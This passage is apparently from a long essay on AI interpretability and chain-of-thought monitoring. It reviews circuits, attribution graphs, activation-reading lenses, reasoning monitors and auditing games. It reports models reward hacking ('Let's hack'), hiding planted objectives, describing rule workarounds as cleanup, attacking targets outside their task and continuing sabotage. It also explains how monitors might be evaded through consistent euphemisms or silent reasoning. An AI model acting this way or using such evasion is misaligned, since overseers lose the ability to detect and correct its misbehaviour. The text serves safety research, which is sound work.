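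Finding the right combinations of neurons is harder. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched a Llama model for small groups of neurons that perform a task together, such as copying or arithmetic, and found thousands. But groups of up to 128 neurons passed its tests for being both necessary and sufficient within a layer on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

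Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone who knows what nearly every neuron represents may still have very little idea how the model reached a particular answer.

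The same article quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who thought the essay was little more than a hunch. That was fair in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits. It became less fair three weeks later, when the companion paper gave measured results, though for a different model and with weaker claims.

### How far opinion moved

The warmest reactions came from people who don't do interpretability research. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or might be right about neurons and wrong about the implications. One observer, quoted by thezvi, joked that half of his feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field greeting a second coming, while the other half was interpretability researchers, including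 Leo Gao, saying that it was "fine". Nanda similarly said the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two groups. He thought the essay sounded true and contained an important insight about how networks form, but he did not think it showed that interpretability would soon be solved, let alone alignment.

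This division is understandable. Nanda's team already relied on probes and steering, which work whether or not single neurons have clear meanings. Readable neurons would give the team one more tool. Someone who had believed that networks were hopelessly tangled had much more to learn from the essay.

Yudkowsky answered the claim with what IBTimes UK calls a pointed parable, and did not accept its conclusions. Mowshowitz interpreted this response as a small drop in Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but Yudkowsky did not state such a drop himself. In 2013 he had asked for a few readable goals, whereas Cammarata was offering labels for millions of neurons.

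## Do readable parts add up to readable reasoning?

To follow how a model gets from a question to an answer, people need to know what each neuron represents, and also which neurons influence which others and what each step contributes.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

Researchers usually start with a behaviour narrow enough to measure, then look for the circuit, or set of connected neurons or features, that produces it. Some parts active at the time will be by-products, so researchers have to intervene on the network to test which parts produce the behaviour. The suspected circuit is necessary if switching it off makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages.

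Induction heads are the standard small example. An attention head is a part of a language model that, at each token, selects some of the earlier tokens and copies information from them. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Brown", and a few pages later the model reads "Captain" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Brown":

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Brown" now carries the information that it came after "Captain".
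2. At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that came after "Captain". It finds "Brown" and makes that word more likely. This later head is the induction head.

Researchers can test this explanation on new inputs. The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it should work on nonsense. When researchers give a model the same random string of tokens twice, the model can't predict the first copy but predicts the second very well. The rule also takes two steps, so an ordinary one-layer network should be unable to follow it, which is also true.

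In March 2022, on their site Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers proposed that induction heads are the main reason language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it. The heads formed quite suddenly during training, just as the models' ability to use earlier text improved. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

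An induction head's computation is readable in the full sense because people can state its rule, point to the parts that carry it out, and predict what will happen on inputs nobody has tried. But the rule is very simple, and researchers first worked it out in networks with only two layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

By 2025 Anthropic had a way to look for circuits without guessing in advance what they did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

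They first built a "replacement model", in which 30 million features from a transcoder stand in for Claude's neurons. This model doesn't match Claude exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copy Claude's attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak contributions. The result is an attribution graph for that one prompt.

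When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, and both routes contribute to the answer.

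All of this describes the replacement model, which might reach the right answer in a different way from Claude. So after labelling and grouping the features, the researchers changed the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

| Change to Claude | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for Dallas | Features for Texas weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Claude gives an answer that is not a capital |
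| Replace the features for Texas with features for California | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California test is the most convincing because, if Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping Texas for California should not have produced Sacramento.

### Rhymes and sums

Although language models write one token at a time, Claude appears to consider possible rhymes before it starts a line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

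The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended in the inserted word. The earlier words changed to lead up to it. For example, a poem about moonlight now included a green meadow. Claude was therefore choosing words partly to reach an ending it had already represented, which is a very modest goal. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack some of these features.

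Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 was less familiar. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. That would make its explanation a mistake rather than a deception, but it still suggests that asking an AI how it works is an unreliable way to find out. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Amodei worried about an AI with a motive to mislead people, but Claude gave a wrong explanation without such a motive.

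Claude used the feature for adding 6 and 9 in unexpected places, the kind of reuse Olah had hoped for. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped Claude predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in these the explanations cover only a small part of what Claude did. A trained person needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. The researchers also copy the attention heads' selections from the real model, so the graph can't show why a head selected one token and not another. For an induction head, this would leave out the central step. Lindsey and colleagues warned that if their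 method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to read what a model represents at each layer instead of tracing every step. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into a ranked list of words.

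Take the activations at one layer and one token as a list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how a tiny change in h would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. The model already has a table of its own, U, which converts its final layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens combines the two:

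scores = U · norm(J · h)

Here norm is a standard rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would tend to make the model output, immediately or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts matters because the model might be about to output a word in one text for reasons that have little to do with what the activations usually mean.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, random swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus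 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

Some swaps worked for several questions. Replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so different circuits evidently used the same representation. But in a wider set of such tests, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

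Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace". In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain shares a small amount of information widely enough for a person to report and reason with it, while most processing goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

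The lens reads only a small part of Claude's activity, which holds perhaps 25 words' worth of content at a time and accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet this part has most of the influence on reasoning in several steps. The researchers used another method to represent intermediate concepts, then split each representation into the part that the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest, which was much larger. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the rest from affecting the readable part.

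Other abilities hardly depend on it. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could likewise become so well practised that it no longer involves anything the lens can read.

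Neel Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. His *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) reports that he and two colleagues reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports less success with that much older and smaller model. Nanda says the lens mainly lets people read a model's variables rather than its algorithm. Someone who sees "spider" and then "8" knows an intermediate step, but not how Claude got from one to the other. He thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

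His team found one possible exception. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases that mean roughly "what does this mean?", and the lens showed them when a sentence's genre was unclear, such as at the first line of a poem. When the team suppressed these phrases, Qwen got worse at identifying what it was reading. If this preliminary result holds up, the lens can sometimes show what a model is about to do as well as what it is thinking about.

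### A copy that describes the activations

A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to describe the model's activations in ordinary prose.

They needed a way to train the copy without knowing the right descriptions, so they trained another copy to turn each description back into activations. The two copies together get a better score the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. After training, the descriptions preserved 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. (The researchers started both copies off on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this the descriptions came out as nonsense.)

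This training never rewards a description for being true, so the researchers had to test for truth separately. For the poem about the carrot, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in a description, converted it back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the model replaced the rabbit rhyme, most often with "mouse" or "house".

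Another test is harder to explain away. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but hidden instructions said even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and shifted the activations to match, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something Opus used to choose its answer.

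The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular collection that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can find such errors by comparing the description with the text, but there is no way to check a claim about a model's intentions directly against those intentions.

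Yudkowsky's 2013 worry about explanations that pass through the AI itself applies here. The copy starts with the same parameters as the model it describes, so if the model had learned to conceal something, the copy might have learned to conceal it too. But unlike a model answering questions about itself, the copy is trained to supply whatever the other copy needs to rebuild the activations, and leaving out something important would usually lower its score.

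But the two copies could both use a euphemism. Suppose the describing copy always writes "malaria curing efficiency modulator" for a plan to build a second AI, and the rebuilding copy learns what the phrase stands for. The activations would be rebuilt accurately, but people reading the description wouldn't learn of the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. This did little harm to the rebuilt activations, so the copies probably don't rely on odd wording or punctuation. But a consistent euphemism would survive translation. To catch one, people need tests that don't involve either copy, such as changing the activations and watching what the model does.

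### Splitting parameters and training sparse models

Activations only show what a model does on the text in front of it. Its parameters also contain whatever it would do on other text, so some researchers try to read them directly. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method that splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original:

parameters = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

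Training makes each component as simple as possible and arranges the components so that the network needs only a few for any given input. Ideally, each component would be one mechanism. The method recovered the mechanisms of toy networks in which researchers already knew them. This is a stricter test than asking whether the components look meaningful, but a method is also most likely to work on toy networks.

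If the method works on large models, it could help with behaviour that no test triggers, because the parameters responsible would still be in the model. It would not entirely solve the problem, since the method learns from examples how to divide the parameters, and a mechanism that none of the examples uses might be mixed in with others.

Other researchers change the model instead of the tool. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. One of these models has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit the researchers found for this task, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end. The model still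 chose correctly when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but it failed when they removed the circuit.

This computation is about as readable as any, and Barez and colleagues class such training as a way to make models interpretable by design. But it took at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary training to reach the same level of ability. The readable circuits are also in the sparse model, so people can learn from them how a network might match quotation marks, but would have to check whether Claude does it the same way.

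### Twenty neurons at 96 per cent

Cammarata's audits left up to 4 per cent of neuron poles unexplained, which sounds like a small gap. Suppose that researchers understand each neuron with probability 0.96, that a mechanism uses 20 neurons, and that understanding one of them makes it no more likely that they understand another. The probability that they understand all 20 is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

If researchers understand 96 per cent of a model's neurons, and their chance of understanding each one is independent of the others, they can completely explain fewer than half of the mechanisms that involve 20 neurons and about 2 per cent of those that involve 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of understanding all the neurons in a 20-neuron mechanism, they would need to understand about 99.7 per cent of neurons.

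How much this matters depends on what people want to know. To notice that a model is planning something, they may need only a few of the 20, just as a reader can follow a sentence with a word missing. To rule out a plan, they need to know that the missing parts don't change the meaning, because a sentence missing the word "not" is still easy to follow but means the opposite.

The neurons that nobody understands may also be concentrated in the same mechanisms. In the extreme case, 96 per cent of mechanisms would be completely understood and the other 4 per cent not understood at all. For someone who wants to fix a typical bug, this is much better than having only 44 per cent completely understood. It could be worse for someone looking for deception, who would have no clues to a completely unexplained mechanism but would have some if only a few of its neurons were unexplained.

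### When several explanations fit

Sometimes two different explanations of a network both pass every test. For example, a network might take two yes-or-no inputs and answer yes if exactly one of them is yes. It might check that at least one input is yes and that they are not both yes. Or it might check whether only the first is yes or only the second is yes. Both rules give the same answers for all four possible pairs of inputs.

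Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on functions like this and searched them exhaustively. They reported in 2025 that many circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit many rules. More than one candidate remained even when they required a rule's intermediate steps to match the network's internal values and checked the match by intervening on those values.

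Two explanations that agree on every possible input predict the network's behavior equally well. People can check for that agreement when a network has only four possible inputs, but a language model has far too many. Two explanations of a language model could agree on every prompt anyone has tried and differ on an important untested one. Someone who wants to repair the model also needs to know which explanation is right in order to know where to make the change.

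Nanda considered an alternative explanation for how models answer the two-step questions. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France. "Champagne" could activate a general direction for French things, "capital" could activate another for capital cities, and their sum might lie close to "Paris". Swapping France for another country would then change the answer, just as it would if the model had reasoned in two steps.

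The explanations differ on timing. If a model first identifies the country and then looks up the capital, swapping the country should work in earlier layers than swapping the capital. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier. Nanda considers this good evidence that Claude uses two steps. But for some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may be right in those cases.

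### Reading goals

Nobody has yet produced a list of a commercial model's goals. Researchers have identified short-term aims, such as the word a model plans to use at the end of a line of verse, and they have found traces of larger goals that they or their colleagues had put in the model.

The best case is a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They taught it that these programs have particular biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to satisfy those biases without admitting it. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the biases were active in every conversation they examined, regardless of topic. With the Jacobian lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began to answer, even when the question was 17 times 23.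 Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal.

Nanda was very impressed that the lens could show this so directly, since many researchers had needed a while to discover the goal. But he pointed out that training a model on a narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time. A goal that developed during ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace.

The words "reward" and "bias" also don't reveal a model's goal, since both might appear in a model whose goal was to avoid being swayed by biased scoring. A goal depends on how concepts fit together, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a collection of concepts without showing this. The prose descriptions could express the difference in goals, but they contain false claims.

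Even this model's behaviour came only partly from its goal. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the bias features contributed rather little, and most of the push towards chocolate came from features for recipes in general. Training had apparently given the model a habit as well as a goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal made a difference. But anyone hoping to retarget such a model by replacing its goal would also have to deal with the habit.

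Gurnee and colleagues tried to change which concepts a model represents internally. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. When they then tested it without interruptions, its dishonesty score on a test about made-up information fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training included no examples of honest behaviour on such tasks. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" now appeared in the lens before it answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

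This is a small step towards what Yudkowsky said in 2022 was missing, a way to put a chosen goal inside a system and verify that it is there. The verification is weaker than it looks, because training a model to talk about honesty will tend to make words about honesty appear in a tool that reads what the model is ready to say. The removal test shows that those words mattered on one set of tasks, but on another test, about deceptive instructions, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

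## Reasoning that models write out in words

The Jacobian lens shows words that a model is ready to output. Since late 2024, the leading models have also written out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read it without such a tool. Nobody at the 2013 meeting foresaw that AI systems would write out their reasoning in this way.

In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning. Developers later trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and rewarded them for correct final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that this text may also reveal things the answer would not, such as an intention to cheat. Training pushes a model to make its answers look helpful and harmless, but it does not have to put the same pressure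 on the chain of thought. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

### Why hard problems force reasoning into the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer passes activations up through a fixed stack of layers, and attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens along the way. Activations don't pass back down, so a result from the top layer can affect the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom like any other text.

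Suppose a model has 100 layers and can do at most one step of reasoning in each. If a problem takes 1,000 steps, and each depends on the one before, the model has to run through its layers at least ten times and write at least nine tokens in between. In practice it will write many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18 bits of information. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply small numbers in their head but need paper for large ones.

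This shows that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, but not that people can understand that text. A model could in principle use words to mean something different from what people mean by them. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they first learn to write from vast amounts of human text and keep using words much as people do.

A written chain of thought is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013 when he spoke of an AI whose concepts were naturally transparent. Its concepts are those of human language, and developers got them while trying to make models better at maths and programming. Yudkowsky had said that the nature of the AI problem itself would have to make transparency easy, and for a while it did.

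His worry about explanations that pass through the AI's own goal-directed process applies only partly to a chain of thought. The model writes the text, but if it needs the text to do a task, it can't write falsehoods there without spoiling its own work. This protection disappears when the model doesn't need the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud, on tasks that a model can't do otherwise, from a mere propensity to do so.

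### The 2025 position paper

The paper's 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included Nanda, Hubinger, Shah and Greenblatt, who disagree on many other questions. The paper calls the readable chain of thought "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety, and proposes that automated monitors read it and flag anything suspicious. Developers could then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or examine it more closely. Such a monitor would miss some misbehaviour, but the paper argues that it is worth having alongside other precautions.

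Korbak and colleagues' argument is strongest for harms that take a lot of planning. An AI that wanted to copy its own parameters out of a company's computers without anyone noticing would probably have to reason at length, and so write some of its reasoning down. They left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. If people routinely trust an AI with something important, it might do great damage in one simple step. Even on a hard task, the text could contain the innocent part of the reasoning and leave out the rest.

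"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the chance to monitor models' written reasoning as fragile because it depends on how developers build and train models. With more training that rewards only correct answers, models might drift away from readable English. New designs might let them reason at length in their activations without writing anything. Training that rewards or penalizes the written reasoning itself can also make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

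Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Does the text reflect the computation?

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, but Claude gave that account afterwards, when asked. Text that a model writes while working out an answer might be more reliable.

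In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

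These are poor results for anyone who wants a full account of how a model reached its answer. But following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the test measures whether models tend to write out their actual reasoning and shows little about whether they need to write it out to solve harder problems. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier experiments had found that sufficiently difficult tasks do force models to reveal their reasoning. The paper proposes having a language model score each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

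A text can also be incomplete and still give away what matters. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, therefore tested whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could answer questions about what the first one did. In some tests the monitor has to tell whether a change to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In others it has to work out which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model's code cheats. The researchers score it on two things at once, which amounts to

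(share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cases it should flag and clears 90 per cent of the rest scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far better when they saw the chain of thought than when they saw only a model's actions and answers, and that longer chains were easier to monitor. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It also promised to report on monitorability when it released new models, much as Korbak and colleagues had asked.

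### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the tests from Guan and colleagues.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
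|---|---|
| Only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Only actions and answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

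The results were less encouraging on other tests. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave seemingly unrelated reasons. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to say outright that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's bland wording is still uncomfortably similar to the "malaria curing efficiency modulator", even though it didn't require a plot to deceive anyone.

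OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write while reasoning. It gave them ordinary exam questions with an extra instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. That question only required remembering a fact, so Astra didn't need to reason in writing to answer it. But a model that can control what it writes while reasoning could also write something misleading if it had a motive to.

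### How much a model can do without writing

Both problems would matter less if Astra still needed to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how much Astra can do without a chain of thought. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately, then estimated its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and they think it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra. They had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

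The new figure is not very reliable. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, so the tasks were too short to show where it begins to fail. A direct calculation gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, from maths problems alone.

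The raw scores are easier to trust. On a test in which each look-up depends on the one before, GPT-5.5 was right 63 per cent of the time without writing anything, and Astra was right every time, even with ten look-ups in a row. On a well-known set of visual puzzles, the score rose from 28 to 92 per cent.

Astra could also use meaningless text. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens presumably gave it more room for parallel calculations, and nobody could learn about those calculations by reading the numbers.

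One commenter on the estimate thought Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter, since a person can think a lot about escaping in 15 minutes, and a model on a long task could do so repeatedly. Another replied that even an hour was too short for serious long-term planning against good monitors, but found the trend very worrying. Because an ordinary transformer has a limited number of layers, one stretch of silent thought can't build on another indefinitely unless something passes through the text or the model's actions.

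Astra's design may be somewhat unusual, however. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* refers to its use of "recurrent depth", which generally means running some layers several times before the model writes a token. This allows more steps of silent reasoning, and is one of the changes Korbak and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The commentary expresses doubt that the design had so little to do with the loss of monitorability. OpenAI is still investigating, but it has found that control over the chain of thought increased along with the ability to work without it.

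### The same trend at Anthropic

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can also do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, and its first claim is that Anthropic's models lack strong "covert capabilities". According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found these capabilities stronger in Mythos 5.2 but not strong enough to overturn the argument.

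*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it was much more likely than earlier Claude models to act in ways that didn't match its written reasoning.

Two leading companies, using different models and different tests, found changes in the same direction within a few months. This makes it less likely that the Astra result was an accident of one training run.

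### Whether this supports the 2013 claim

For roughly two years, people could read much of the reasoning of the most capable AI systems, though hardly anyone had worked to make that possible. This is the best evidence so far that transparency can be easier than Yudkowsky expected. But those models behaved well mostly because of their training, not because anyone read their reasoning.

This transparency depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, and the better they get, the less they need to write for any given task. An optimist can answer that more capable models will take on harder tasks, which will still require long chains of thought. OpenAI's research supports this, since it found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. But a dangerous act does not become harder as models improve. If slipping a flaw into a program takes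 an expert 20 minutes of thought, a model may once have needed to write out its reasoning to do it, but soon it may not. Far more of these acts would be easy for the machines Yudkowsky had in mind.

Developers could still make sacrifices to keep the text readable, by choosing designs that need it or by holding back models that don't. OpenAI released Astra, arguing that the model was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, though, so some of the improvement could be because there was less to read. That would explain all of it only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. In one of the tests that looked only at actions, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assigned task in 55.4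 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did.

OpenAI says that if later models lose as much monitorability again, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking at alternatives, including monitors that read activations. It also says it will not accept further losses beyond a limit, which it did not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

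## Has reading the internals caught misaligned behaviour?

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will depend more on tools that read activations, and these tools have only a short record of finding misaligned behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested them on models in which a colleague had planted a flaw, so that someone knew the right answer. In 2026 they also used them on models that had broken into real organisations' computers.

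### The auditing game of March 2025

The model that secretly tried to please reward models, and suggested chocolate in soup, came from one of these trials. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

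The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and either might have been enough, so their success doesn't show that reading the internals was necessary. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly with documents that described the reward models' biases, so a team that found those documents had nearly identified the objective. Developers who audit their own models also have the training data, but it is unlikely to contain a description of a flaw that nobody planted.

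People can't play the game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. AI agents can, and in July 2025 Anthropic reported what happened when it had agents play it many times. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42 per cent of the time. Both the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by talking to it. So the internals helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. (The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the percentages may flatter them.)

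### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of tests. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

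The tools that helped most used only the suspect model's inputs and outputs. One of them had a second language model write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped only with the models easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With models trained more robustly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did particularly badly, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

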